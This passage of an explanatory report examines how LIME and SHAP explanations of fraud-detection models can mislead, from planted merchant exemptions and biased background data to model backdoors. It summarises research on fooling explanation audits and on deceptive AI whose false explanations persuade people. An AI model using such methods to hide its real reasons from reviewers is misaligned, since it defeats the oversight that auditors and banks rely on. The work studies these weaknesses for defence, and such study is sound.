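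Schneider and colleagues use a different grid, based on whether the reported prediction is the model's own and whether the explanation is true to the model. A bank that accurately reports the gift voucher's score and its explanation counts as truthful on both, even though the payment was fraudulent. The grid helps separate a detector that makes mistakes from a system that reports scores the detector never gave.

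They also propose a measure of how far an explanation departs from the faithful one:

explanation fidelity = 1 − ‖H* − H‖ / ‖H*‖

H* is the list of attributions from a trusted reference method, such as SHAP, and H is the list that the reader sees. The double bars stand for the size of a list, for example the square root of the sum of its squared values. An exact copy of the reference has a fidelity of 1, and a list of zeros has a fidelity of 0. Fidelity is negative if a list differs from the reference by more than a list of zeros would. Schneider and colleagues accept that the reference method may be imperfect, so high fidelity does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

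### Agreement with the displayed decision

The analyst sees the explanation next to the score, so a false explanation has to fit the score to convince her. Suppose a fraudulent payment gets a low score of 0.04, but its explanation shows large positive attributions for a new device and a high amount. Those features suggest fraud, so the mismatch would give her a reason to investigate. A list of irrelevant features might look like a software fault. To keep her from looking further, the explanation has to give her reasons to think the payment is legitimate.

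Under SHAP's sum rule, the attributions must add up to the payment's score minus the reference payment's score, so some mismatches are easy to find. If someone attached the television order's attributions of 0.40 and 0.45 to the payment that scored 0.04, they would total 0.85. The correct total is −0.01, because the original reference payment scores 0.05. LIME has no equivalent rule. If the software displays the simple model's fitted score, a reader can check whether it is close to the detector's score, but nothing more.

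What the reader knows also limits which false reasons could convince her. A fraud analyst knows a lot about payments but often little about the model. She may find it odd that a large payment would lower a fraud score, but she cannot tell whether an attribution of 0.45 should have been 0.30. She would find it hardest to fault a reason that fits both theft and an ordinary purchase, such as a high price at a furniture shop.

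In two experiments, people saw explanations that supported a wrong answer, though neither experiment concerned payments. Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 people online in the United States and kept the answers of 140. Each participant saw 25 film reviews that a model had supposedly classified as positive or negative, with highlights on the words that supported the classification. For some reviews, the researchers had swapped the classification and highlighted words that supported the swapped one. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each classification was correct. The average rating was 3.74 for the model's real classifications and 3.58 for the swapped ones. The difference was statistically significant but small, even though participants could read the reviews for themselves.

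*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,192 people rated their belief in news headlines before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. Some saw only a false verdict, while others also saw a false explanation. GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is false because...". The false verdicts with explanations were more convincing than honest ones. The effect may be weaker with LIME or SHAP, because a written argument can persuade in ways that a list of attributions cannot.

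In both experiments, the false explanation always agreed with the displayed answer, and people often accepted it. It is reasonable to infer that a mismatch would arouse suspicion, but neither experiment tested this or measured how much less often people would accept the explanation.

### An honest miss

Suppose the thief uses the cardholder's computer to order the television. The payment is large but doesn't come from a new device, so it scores 0.20 and raises no alert. SHAP attributes 0.15 to A and 0 to D. The detector has missed a fraud, and the faithful explanation already makes the payment look harmless.

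The attributions must add up to 0.15, so shifting some of that total from the payment amount to another feature would make the explanation less faithful without making the payment look any more legitimate.

If the cardholder disputes the charge, the reviewer can see from the explanation that the detector missed the fraud because a large amount from a familiar device adds little to the score. That may be a reason to change the detector. The reviewer might wrongly take the harmless-looking explanation as evidence against the cardholder's complaint, but that would be her own mistake, not the result of anyone concealing anything.

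### A planted exemption for one merchant

In the next case, someone has added a rule to the detector so that every payment to merchant Z scores 0.04. A thief places a large order with merchant Z from a new device, which would score 0.90 without the rule. Schneider and colleagues' definitions cover this kind of dishonesty, since they allow the deceiver's model to be an honest model with a few decisions altered by simple rules.

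SHAP treats the merchant as a third feature, Z, and measures the payment against the original reference, which has none of the three features and scores 0.05. The effect of adding Z depends on which features are already present:

| Features already present | Score before Z | Score after Z | Change | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 2 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.11 | 1 |
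| A | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.16 | 1 |
| D and A | 0.90 | 0.04 | −0.86 | 2 |

The average over all six orders is −0.335. The same calculation gives 0.15 for D and 0.175 for A. A reviewer who saw these attributions would see that the merchant had offset both warning signs, and she could ask why. There might be a good reason, such as years of trading without a dispute, but if nobody could give one, she would have found the exemption.

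A false explanation could keep her from asking:

| | Faithful SHAP explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New device (D) | 0.150 | 0 |
| Large amount (A) | 0.175 | −0.010 |
| Merchant (Z) | −0.335 | 0 |
| Sum | −0.010 | −0.010 |

Both columns have the correct total, so the sum rule cannot show which one is false. It would reveal a cruder deception, such as setting Z to zero and leaving the other two attributions unchanged, because the total would then be 0.325 instead of −0.010. It would also reveal an explanation calculated from the detector as it was before the exemption, because those attributions total 0.85.

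The false explanation has a fidelity of about −0.01 on the measure that Schneider and colleagues propose, so it is no closer to the faithful explanation than a list of zeros would be. The reviewer can't calculate this figure without the faithful attributions, which she doesn't have.

She might still become suspicious. According to the false explanation, a new device had no effect and a large amount slightly lowered the score, and both claims conflict with what she knows about fraud. She could also compare the order with one that differs only in its merchant. Schneider and colleagues prove that nobody can consistently deny a feature's influence if two inputs differ only in that feature and receive different decisions. The same order from another merchant would score 0.90 and raise an alert, which contradicts the claim that the merchant had no effect. Schneider and colleagues caution that real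 records may not contain such a pair.

Even the faithful explanations show the exemption clearly only for risky payments. When a payment to merchant Z involves neither a new device nor a large amount, the merchant's attribution is −0.01. It is −0.06 with only a new device and −0.085 with only a large amount. A reviewer who checked the unaltered explanations for a few ordinary purchases from merchant Z might see nothing unusual.

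The exemption lets the fraudulent order through, and would do so even if the bank had no explanation software. The false explanation can hide the exemption from anyone who later reviews the order. This case fully meets the definition because the detector has misclassified a fraudulent payment and someone has deliberately hidden the cause.

Most of merchant Z's customers may be honest, and their payments also score 0.04, correctly. A false explanation of one of those scores does not conceal a misclassification, but it does hide the rule that will misclassify a payment when a thief exploits it.

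### A correct alert with false reasons

The thief's original television order, with its score of 0.90, is the only one of the three payments whose explanation someone would routinely read.

As long as the score and the reference payment stay the same, a false explanation cannot reduce the total below 0.85, so a manipulator could only move it to features that the analyst considers innocent. Suppose the bank also records whether a customer is shopping in the evening, which does not affect the detector's score. A false explanation might give 0.05 to the new device instead of 0.40, 0.10 to the large amount instead of 0.45, and the remaining 0.70 to evening shopping. Its fidelity would be about −0.42, well below that of the false explanation for merchant Z. An analyst who knew that the cardholder often shops after work might decide that the score was too high.

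The analyst would have to clear the alert despite a score of 0.90 on her screen. The transaction's details would still show the new device and the large amount, and the usual next step is to telephone the cardholder, who would say that he had not ordered a television. If she skipped the call and cleared the alert, the bank would lose the money because of her error. The false explanation would have helped to cause that error, but it would not have concealed a misclassification, because the detector would have classified the payment correctly.

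Of the three payments, only the order to merchant Z involves someone using a false explanation to hide why the detector missed a fraud. If the deception works, the exemption stays in place, and the next fraudulent order to merchant Z will also score 0.04. The false explanation for the correctly flagged television order comes closest to giving an analyst innocent reasons for a fraudulent payment, but it cannot make the order look ordinary because it still has to account for a score of 0.90. The honest miss looks ordinary without any manipulation.

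## Why an explanation can differ from the decision it explains

The false explanation for merchant Z was possible because an explanation can list reasons other than the ones that produced the score. With LIME and SHAP, this can happen even if nobody has tampered with the software. Both methods explain a payment's score using the detector's scores for other records, most of them artificial. Someone has to decide what those records are, how to code their features and how many to create. Each decision can change the attributions without changing the detector or the payment's score.

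### Transactions that never occur

Suppose a bank records whether a shop sells only online and whether the customer paid without presenting the card. An online-only shop has no card terminal, so none of its real payments are made by presenting a card. SHAP still has the detector score such a payment when it compares an order from an online-only shop with an ordinary purchase at a till. The detector's training data contained no such payment, so the score could be almost anything.

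The table shows two invented detectors that differ only in their score for the impossible payment.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shop, card present (the reference) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary shop, card not present | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Online-only shop, card not present (the payment) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Online-only shop, card present (impossible) | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| SHAP attribution of O | 0.05 | 0.35 |
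| SHAP attribution of N | 0.10 | −0.20 |

The two detectors give the same output for every payment that can occur, so they raise the same alerts and miss the same frauds. Yet according to the explanations, the missing card raised the score in Detector 1 and lowered it in Detector 2. Both sets of attributions are calculated correctly, and each adds up to 0.15. The explanation for Detector 2 would still mislead a reviewer, because on real payments that detector gives a higher score when the card is not present.

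*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives an example using a table of loan applications with columns for age and life stage (young, middle or older), which is determined by age. For a rejected applicant aged 35, Kernel SHAP ranked life stage first, with an attribution of 0.23. Its calculation included inconsistent records, such as a 35-year-old labelled "older", a label taken from a 63-year-old in the background data. When the researchers allowed only consistent combinations, the attribution for life stage dropped to zero and age ranked first. They calculated all the values exactly, over every set of features and every background record, so sampling error cannot explain the change.

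Payment data contain many such dependencies, because banks calculate several features from the same card history. Artificial records also tend to look different from real ones as a group. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that someone who controls a model can exploit this difference to make its explanations hide the feature that actually decides the outcome. They started with models that used a single sensitive feature and nothing else. They then altered the models so that an unrelated feature would appear in the explanations as a substitute. The SHAP results with one substitute feature were:

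| Dataset | Deciding feature | Cases where it lost first place | Decisions that matched the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants in Florida | race | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | racial make-up | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | gender | 85% | 80% |

LIME's explanations were easier to manipulate than SHAP's. The deciding feature lost first place in LIME's rankings in 100%, 100% and 91% of cases. The altered models made the same decisions as the originals every time. With two substitute features, the deciding feature lost first place in SHAP's rankings in only 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the sum rule, which tends to spread the total over several features.

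A feature that no longer ranks first in an explanation can still appear in it. In the researchers' example of a SHAP explanation, race is much less prominent after the alteration but still has some weight. SHAP explanations also hid the deciding feature most completely on the dataset where the altered model changed a quarter of the decisions. The percentages come from the tenth of each dataset that the researchers held back for testing, which for the loans means 100 applicants. A fraud detector would also depend on many features, and the experiments do not show how well the method would hide one of them.

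Drawing on this and related work, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue more generally in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that no method that explains a finished model from the outside can certify that the model reasons fairly. Even if they are right, most explanations of unaltered models could still be accurate.

### The choice of background data

The television order scored 0.90. SHAP attributed 0.40 of that score to the new device (D) and 0.45 to the large amount (A) when it compared the order with a reference payment that had neither feature. These attributions change if the reference payment also comes from a new device.

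| Reference | Score of reference | D | A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| New device only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half of each | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

In the second row, the order and the reference have the same value for D, so swapping them changes nothing and D gets zero. The amount gets the whole difference of 0.75. The third row is the average of the first two. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves the general rule that the SHAP values for a set of background records are the average of the values for each record alone. The detector and the order's score are the same in all three rows.

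Any of the three can be a legitimate answer. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets SHAP values as explaining why the model returned this score rather than the reference score. An analyst reviewing payments from new devices might well want to know why one scored 0.90 when most score 0.15. The second row answers her question, and the first would tell her something she already knows. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the background to fit the comparison the reader wants to make.

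*Do not explain without context* (2021) examines a borrower who defaulted although the model had given him a score near the middle of the range. It explains his score three times, comparing him with all applicants, with those who defaulted and with those who repaid. The importance of the features differed between the three explanations. The comparisons with all applicants and with those who repaid gave more similar results, because most applicants had repaid.

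The choice of background misleads when the reader has a different comparison in mind. The same order from the cardholder's usual computer would have scored 0.20 and raised no alert, but an analyst who saw "new device: 0" and assumed a comparison with everyday payments would conclude that the device had not affected the score. If her screen also showed the reference score, she could notice that it was 0.15 instead of 0.05, but only if she knew which to expect. Sarpong and Commey similarly regard dependence on the background as a failure only if a researcher does not state which background they used, or presents the result as the only correct one.

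Changing the background data can change even the signs of the attributions. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives the example of a model that adds up its four inputs, which are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a background of zeros, the attributions are also 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against 100 random records with values between 0 and 10, all four attributions are negative, because the inputs are lower than the background averages. Someone who saw only the negative attributions might think the inputs reduce the output.

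A dishonest choice of background records can look like an ordinary one. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) showed that a company could choose real records that cut a sensitive feature's attribution by a median of about 90% on two datasets and 50% on two others, without altering the model or failing the auditor's statistical tests. These figures are for explanations of the average difference in scores between two groups of people, so they may not apply to the explanation of a single payment.

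### How features are grouped and coded

Before a model receives any data, someone decides how to record each fact in columns. Suppose the bank records a new device in two columns, one for the device and one for the browser, which always change together in its data. If the detector treats the device as new only when both columns have changed, every real payment gets the same score as before. For the television order, measured against the original reference, SHAP now gives 0.25 to each of the two columns and 0.35 to the amount.

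The amount was only slightly ahead of the device before, at 0.45 to 0.40, and now it clearly leads every other entry. But the two device columns together account for 0.50, more than the amount, so a reader who looks only at the top of the list would wrongly conclude that the amount mattered most.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested the effect of such choices on two sets of US census data from Virginia, one on the incomes of 46,144 people and the other on the public health insurance of 25,524. The models used gradient boosting. In one set of experiments, the researchers grouped ages into ranges and trained a new model each time. In the other, they kept a model trained on exact ages and changed only the data used in the explanation.

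When the researchers retrained the model, the rank of age changed by as many as 20 places for some people. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. When they kept the model fixed and sorted ages into 12 equal ranges, age dropped from first place to fifth for one person, and its weight fell from 0.99 to 0.37. Combining racial categories had a similar effect. On the insurance data, putting White and Black people in one category reduced the importance of race almost to zero.

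Hwang and colleagues also searched for age ranges that would make age look as unimportant as possible. To check that the explanations still fitted the decisions, they counted how often the attributions added up to the model's original decision. They did so in about 89% to 97% of cases, depending on the dataset and the number of ranges, and in at least 98% of cases for the racial groupings. An auditor who checked only whether the explanation supported the decision would therefore have found little wrong.

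Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, followed up with a more tightly controlled experiment and found a smaller effect. He trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on older US census data, grouped ages in six different ways and explained the same 120 people's scores each time. He also repeated each explanation, changing only the random sampling, to see how much the attributions vary by chance. With Kernel SHAP, the attribution of age changed by more than chance variation in all six cases. For 45% to 94% of people, the change was large even though the model's decision stayed the same. But the ranking of the features hardly changed, and the top three were typically the same.

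The two studies may differ partly because they count features differently. The income data has only eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts each category of job or marital status as a separate entry. Many of those entries probably have attributions close to zero, so a tiny change can move them several places. Patel used 12 entries, one for each fact. The studies also used different models, and neither isolates the cause of the difference.

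Patel also proves that when the model stays fixed and Kernel SHAP explains it through grouped ages, the result is exactly the explanation of the original model for a person of a different age, measured against background people whose ages have also changed. In one of his groupings, everyone from 44 to 90 was treated as 67, so a 45-year-old received the explanation for a 67-year-old. A bank that trained its detector on exact amounts but explained it with amounts grouped into ranges would similarly explain a payment the customer did not make.

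### Correlated features

SHAP's original definition avoids impossible transactions by averaging over past payments that share the values of the features still present. When features are correlated, however, this conditional method can assign importance to a feature that the detector does not use.

The 1,000 training payments from the earlier Tree SHAP example now have a third feature, E, which marks an unfamiliar internet address. In this bank's data, every payment from a new device comes from an unfamiliar address, and no other payment does. The detector does not use the address.

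| | Background values filled in independently | Conditional on the features present |
|---|---|---|
| New device (D) | 0.270 | 0.129 |
| Unfamiliar address (E) | 0 | 0.129 |
| Large amount (A) | 0.375 | 0.387 |
| Sum | 0.645 | 0.645 |

The conditional method splits the credit equally between D and E, because knowing one is as good as knowing the other. The other method correctly gives E no credit, but it requires scoring payments from a new device at a familiar address, which never occur. That did no harm here because the detector ignores the address, but with the online-only shop, the same procedure made the result depend on a meaningless score.

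Lee and colleagues describe this as a conflict between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Their method keeps the background data but rules out combinations that break known dependencies, such as that between age and life stage. In their example, though, life stage received an attribution of zero because age already determines it, so the zero alone does not prove that the model ignored life stage.

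The choice of method depends on the reader's question. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends independent filling for explaining the model itself, and the conditional method for explaining the wider system in which impossible combinations would cause problems. A reviewer who asks why the detector missed a fraud is asking about the model. For tree models, Sarpong and Commey likewise suggest reporting the independent values by default and discussing the conditional ones when features are closely related. They also cite a theorem that the two values can differ by any factor when features are perfectly correlated.

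### Sampling noise

LIME and Kernel SHAP use random sampling, so their attributions can vary between runs. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem on credit risk data and proposes two measures of how much repeated explanations agree.

In the census experiment, Patel found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than Kernel SHAP across repeated runs. The two methods had different computing budgets, so this comparison applies only to the settings he used. Grouping people's ages changed LIME's attribution for age by more than the random variation between runs in only two of the six cases. Without the repeated runs, he might have mistaken noise for an effect of the grouping.

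The stability of an explanation also depends on the type of model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME explanations for four kinds of tree model, with higher scores for steadier explanations. On German credit data, explanations of a random forest scored 0.79, while those of LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, scored 0.64. LIME's scores were lower than SHAP's throughout.

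Noise is the easiest of these weaknesses to notice because the attributions change on a second run, and using more synthetic transactions reduces it. The other weaknesses can produce the same misleading attributions every time. If a team's SHAP values are perfectly repeatable, sampling is not a problem, but the background data may still not suit the question, or the detector may have scored impossible payments.

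### Rare fraud, anonymised features and tree models

The experiments by Slack and colleagues, Laberge and colleagues, and Hwang and colleagues used data on criminal records, crime rates, loans, incomes, health insurance and the marketing of bank deposits, but not on transaction fraud. The weaknesses are in the explanation methods, so they apply to fraud detectors too, but the size of the effects could be quite different.

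Because fraud is rare, the published agreement percentages are a poor guide to how visible an altered model would be to a bank. In the best SHAP result in the table above, the altered model matched the original on 91% of decisions. At that rate, 90,000 decisions would change in the invented set of a million payments. The original detector raised only 2,000 alerts, so the bank would very likely notice. But a manipulator might achieve much closer agreement on payment data, and even 99.9% would allow 1,000 changed decisions, which could be half of all the alerts.

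The rarity of fraud also affects the background data. According to Laberge and colleagues, some explanation programs in the SHAP software pick 100 records at random when the user supplies more. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 100 live payments has about a 10% chance of containing any fraud. A sample of the same size from training data with equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments would contain about 50 fraudulent ones.

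In the invented detector, with the 1,000 fraud-heavy training payments as background, the television order's new device has an attribution of 0.27 and its large amount 0.375. Suppose the background is instead a sample of 100 live payments, of which 90 have neither feature, five have only a new device and five have only a large amount. The attributions are then about 0.40 and 0.44. Two teams at the same bank could get these different results for the same payment without either making a mistake.

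Anonymised features make the problem harder to study. Most features in the public card dataset from 2013 come from principal component analysis, which produces features with no linear correlation between them. A bank's own features, such as daily spending and the number of payments that day, are often strongly correlated. Experiments on the public data could therefore understate the problems correlation causes in practice. Researchers also cannot check whether a synthetic transaction is impossible, such as one with a card present at an online-only shop, because nobody can tell either fact from anonymised features such as V14 and V17.

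For tree models, Tree SHAP has no noise from sampling feature sets, although a random choice of 100 background records can still change the attributions. Slack and colleagues tested LIME and Kernel SHAP, and their percentages do not apply to the path-dependent variant of Tree SHAP because it creates no synthetic transactions. Laberge and colleagues tested tree models, but their result applies only when the user supplies background data. A bank that uses the path-dependent variant avoids that risk, but its attributions then depend on the order of the tree's splits.

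Some evidence from fraud data suggests that explanations of unaltered tree models are usually informative. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) tested, on about 590,000 transactions, whether the features SHAP ranked highest were enough to detect fraud and how much detection worsened without them. SHAP did well on both tests with XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model, and poorly with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The tests measure how well the rankings work across many transactions, so SHAP can do well on them and still give a misleading explanation of a single payment.

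## Who could alter an explanation and what they would need

Someone added a rule to the detector that exempted merchant Z, and someone separately falsified the explanation that would have revealed the rule. Most people with a reason to do this don't have access to the detector, the background data or the program that calculates the attributions, and those who do usually have an easier way to hide a fraud.

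The table shows a plausible division of access, although arrangements differ between firms.

| | What they can change | What they might gain | An easier route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside thief | his own payment | goods or money | make the payment look ordinary |
| Fraud analyst | the decision on an alert | a bribe | clear the alert |
| Model developer | the detector, often the background data, sometimes the display | a bribe, a bonus or protection from blame | pass off an exemption as a business rule |
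| Outside supplier | the detector and perhaps the explanation software | a renewed contract | present flattering test results |
| The bank | all of these, and the threshold | lower costs or no penalty | monitor fewer payments |

### What an outside thief controls

A thief can change only parts of the payment. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) writes that attackers can often manipulate features such as transaction frequency, merchant category and device data, but not features such as account age and date of birth. The thief can pick another shop or device but can't change the cardholder's spending history.

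If the detector and the background data stay the same, each payment has exactly one SHAP explanation. The invented detector has four possible payments, measured here against the original reference:

| Payment | Score | New device (D) | Large amount (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither feature | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| new device only | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| large amount only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |
| both features | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

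The thief cannot combine the score in one row with the explanation in another. If he uses the cardholder's computer so that the explanation no longer lists a new device, the score also drops from 0.90 to 0.20. The payment then raises no alert, so he has evaded detection as well as obtained a harmless explanation.

A thief has more room to alter the explanation when the detector uses dozens of features, because two payments can then have the same score but different attributions. Mia and Pritom (2025) warn in *Explainable but Vulnerable* that an attacker could use this to make an analyst dismiss a threat that the model had correctly flagged. At a bank, the analyst would still see the high score and would normally telephone the cardholder, so the thief would do better to lower the score.

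Baviskar tested how far small changes to borrowers' records could disrupt a neural network that predicts default. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, fell from about 0.74 to 0.66 (guessing would give 0.50). But Baviskar assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model. A card thief normally learns only whether the payment went through, so the result probably overstates what a thief could do.

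### What a thief gains after the payment goes through

Once a payment has passed without an alert, its explanation matters only if someone reviews it later, most likely after a dispute. By then the thief already has the goods, and he has no reason to care whether the reviewer understands why the detector missed the fraud unless he plans to use the same weakness again.

Suppose a gang places ten fraudulent orders a week with merchant Z, at £900 each. If a reviewer finds the exemption after four weeks, the gang has taken £36,000. If a false explanation delays the discovery until week 26, the gang takes another £198,000, which is a substantial motive for falsifying the explanation. But by then it would have placed 260 orders. If cardholders disputed three-quarters of them, as in the invented count, the bank would have 195 complaints about one merchant and could spot the pattern without reading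 any explanations.

The gang would also need someone inside the bank or its supplier to plant the exemption. A thief working alone has to rely on weaknesses the detector already has, such as its low scores for large orders from a familiar device. Faithful explanations of those payments already look harmless, so he doesn't need to falsify them.

Other attacks offer a criminal more than manipulating explanations does. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 types of attack on financial AI in four groups: corrupting the training data or the model, altering inputs to change a decision, planting instructions for language models, and defeating identity checks with deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio). All four can lead directly to a wrong decision, and they don't include manipulating explanations. The omission is only weak evidence that criminals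 don't do this, because the survey covers research papers rather than real incidents.

### Tests on phishing, intrusion, malware and fraudulent shops

Mia and Pritom compared six published methods of manipulating explanations on four security datasets, which covered phishing websites, network intrusions, malware and fraudulent online shops. In each test, the aim was to change the explanation without changing the model's prediction. Four methods required access to the model or the background data and were meant to hide one chosen feature. The other two changed individual records, which the researchers think anyone could do, including an ordinary user.

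| What changed | Explanation | Example of the result |
|---|---|---|
| the model | SHAP | Phishing: the chosen feature fell from second place to the bottom of the list. |
| the model | LIME and SHAP | Fraudulent shops: the chosen feature always ranked third with LIME, then vanished from the features shown. |
| the model | LIME | Intrusions: the chosen feature's average weight fell from 0.35 to 0.14, and it dropped from first place to third. |
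| the background data | SHAP | Intrusions: the chosen feature's attribution changed sign. |
| individual records | SHAP | Malware: the ranking of features hardly changed. |
| individual records | gradient-based | The method succeeded in 8% of cases on fraudulent shops and 0% on the other three datasets. |

The method in the second row, from Slack and colleagues, worked on every dataset and with every type of model in the study. Changing the model did not always work as well. Two variants of the first method left the chosen feature's true importance visible.

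The third method made the model for the intrusion data noticeably worse, lowering its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 82.13 to 76.89. A five-point fall in recall would mean 50 more missed frauds in the invented count, and the bank would start to learn of them from disputes within weeks. But on the other datasets the altered models scored about as well as the originals, so a bank couldn't rely on a drop in performance to detect the alteration.

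Manipulating the background data most clearly changed the explanations of linear models and neural networks. With Tree SHAP and Kernel SHAP, the chosen feature's importance stayed about the same while the importance of other features changed unpredictably. Laberge and colleagues were much more successful against tree models, so the evidence conflicts on the type of detector that banks probably use most.

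The two methods open to an outsider were far less effective. Mia and Pritom measured the change in SHAP's rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation never fell below 0.92, and the method that reached 0.92 had to give some features values far outside their normal range.

The last method targets gradient-based explanations, which measure how sensitive a neural network's output is to each input, so its results don't apply directly to LIME or SHAP. Mia and Pritom tried it on 50 records from each dataset, so the 8% success rate represents four fraudulent-shop records. In the one successful case they show in detail, the ranking of the features barely changed, and the altered record gave the length of a web address as a fraction of a character, which is as impossible as a payment record showing 3.7 purchases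 in a day.

The 50 malware records took 22 hours, or about 27 minutes each. A thief could do such calculations before making a purchase, so the time alone would not stop him. He would have more trouble getting the bank's model to run them on.

The last method may be stronger than these failures suggest. Its inventors reported success in at least 97.5% of cases on 1,000 malware samples. They released no code, so Mia and Pritom had to write their own version, which may explain some of the difference.

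None of the six tests hid a fraud that the model had missed. Malicious records that the model had classified correctly kept that classification, and only the explanation changed. Malicious records also made up between 35% and 51% of each dataset, compared with 0.1% of the synthetic payment dataset.

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, came closer to disguising a missed fraud by changing an Android malware classifier's decision and explanation together, so that malware was labelled harmless with an innocent-looking explanation. They used neither LIME nor SHAP, and their data contained no payments. They also assumed that the attacker controls the model's training, and they note that an intruder could achieve the same result by replacing the whole model. A thief who could do that at a bank would effectively have an insider's access.

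### Employees of the bank

Bank employees sometimes help criminals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* (2024) describes three money-laundering networks that moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts, one of them with the help of five employees.

An analyst who wanted to help a thief could clear the alert, but she would risk being blamed when the cardholder disputed the payment and the file showed who had cleared it. A false explanation listing innocent reasons would give her an excuse. Analysts can normally only read explanations, so she would need help from a colleague with access to the software that produces or displays them.

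A model developer has more ways to alter an explanation, and how much he would need to alter depends on who calculates it. If his own team runs the explanation program, he could both plant merchant Z's exemption in the detector and falsify the attributions. If validators run SHAP on their own copy of the detector, with their own background data, he controls only the model. He would then need a detector that produces misleading explanations even when the explanation program is unaltered. Slack and colleagues built models that do this, but his would have to keep doing it each time the bank retrained the detector.

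More simply, he could give a plausible business reason for merchant Z's exemption, which might satisfy even a reviewer who had seen the faithful explanation.

A developer at the investment firm Two Sigma allegedly tampered with its models, although these were investment models and not fraud detectors. *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), an announcement by the US markets regulator, the SEC, alleges that Jian Wu secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly claimed that they produced original forecasts when his changes had made them copy the forecasts of other models. The SEC puts the harm to some clients at $165 million or more, which Two Sigma repaid.

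The U.S. Department of Justice has also brought criminal charges, alleging that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release, and that the firm paid him about $23 million for the year as a result of the deception. It also alleges that he changed the models again to hide the scheme after the firm uncovered it. The announcements of the charges do not establish that these allegations are true.

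Two Sigma may have made tampering easier. Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reports the SEC's allegation that employees had noticed vulnerabilities in the firm's models years before it addressed them. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the allegation.

If the allegations are true, one employee with a financial motive altered important models for nearly two years. He did not need to falsify an explanation, because the firm rewarded him for the models' apparent performance. A bank developer who wanted a bonus would have the same incentive to falsify test results. The developer would have a reason to falsify LIME or SHAP output only if colleagues relied on it to approve the model or investigate its errors.

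### Outside suppliers

Suppliers provide more than half of the AI systems that UK financial firms rate as highly material, according to the survey that Lewis Silkin summarises. A supplier that builds a fraud detector controls its training. If it also provides the explanation software and a default set of background data, it has everything a dishonest developer at the bank would have, and an alteration could reach several banks at once. Noppel and colleagues point out that firms also commonly outsource training to computing platforms, which gives another company access.

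The supplier as a company would gain little from letting thieves through, so its motive is more likely to be commercial. If its detector misses frauds because it relies too heavily on whether the device is familiar, faithful explanations of those frauds would reveal this design fault to the bank. False ones might instead suggest that thieves had found an unusual new method.

A false explanation could not hide the number of frauds that cardholders dispute, because the bank counts these itself. Before the sale, a supplier could mislead the bank more easily by quoting its detector's accuracy, since even a detector that never raises an alert is 99.9% accurate in the invented count. After the sale, it could refuse to reveal how the detector works by calling this a trade secret. Neither tactic requires changing the explanations, and the supplier could defend both as normal business practice.

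An employee of the supplier, acting for himself rather than the company, could sell an exemption to a gang just as a bank's own developer could. The bank might find it harder to check who had changed the model.

### The bank itself

The bank can change anything in the system, including which payments the detector scores. In the invented example, it could raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95. The television order would keep its score and its faithful explanation, but it would no longer raise an alert.

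It would also lose money on the television. This gives banks a much stronger reason to catch card fraud than to catch money laundering, in which criminals use accounts to move money they have already obtained. A bank that misses a laundered transfer may lose nothing directly, and it saves the cost of an investigation. The two enforcement cases below concern money laundering, so they show how a bank can hide monitoring failures but are weaker evidence of how often a bank would want to hide missed card fraud.

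If a monitoring system never examines a transaction, it produces no score for it and therefore no explanation that anyone could alter. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, TD Bank intentionally excluded from its automated monitoring all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the US network for payments such as wages and direct debits), most cheques and many other transaction types. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. Senior executives had put a flat budget ahead of adequate controls. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed with its parent company to pay $1.8 billion.

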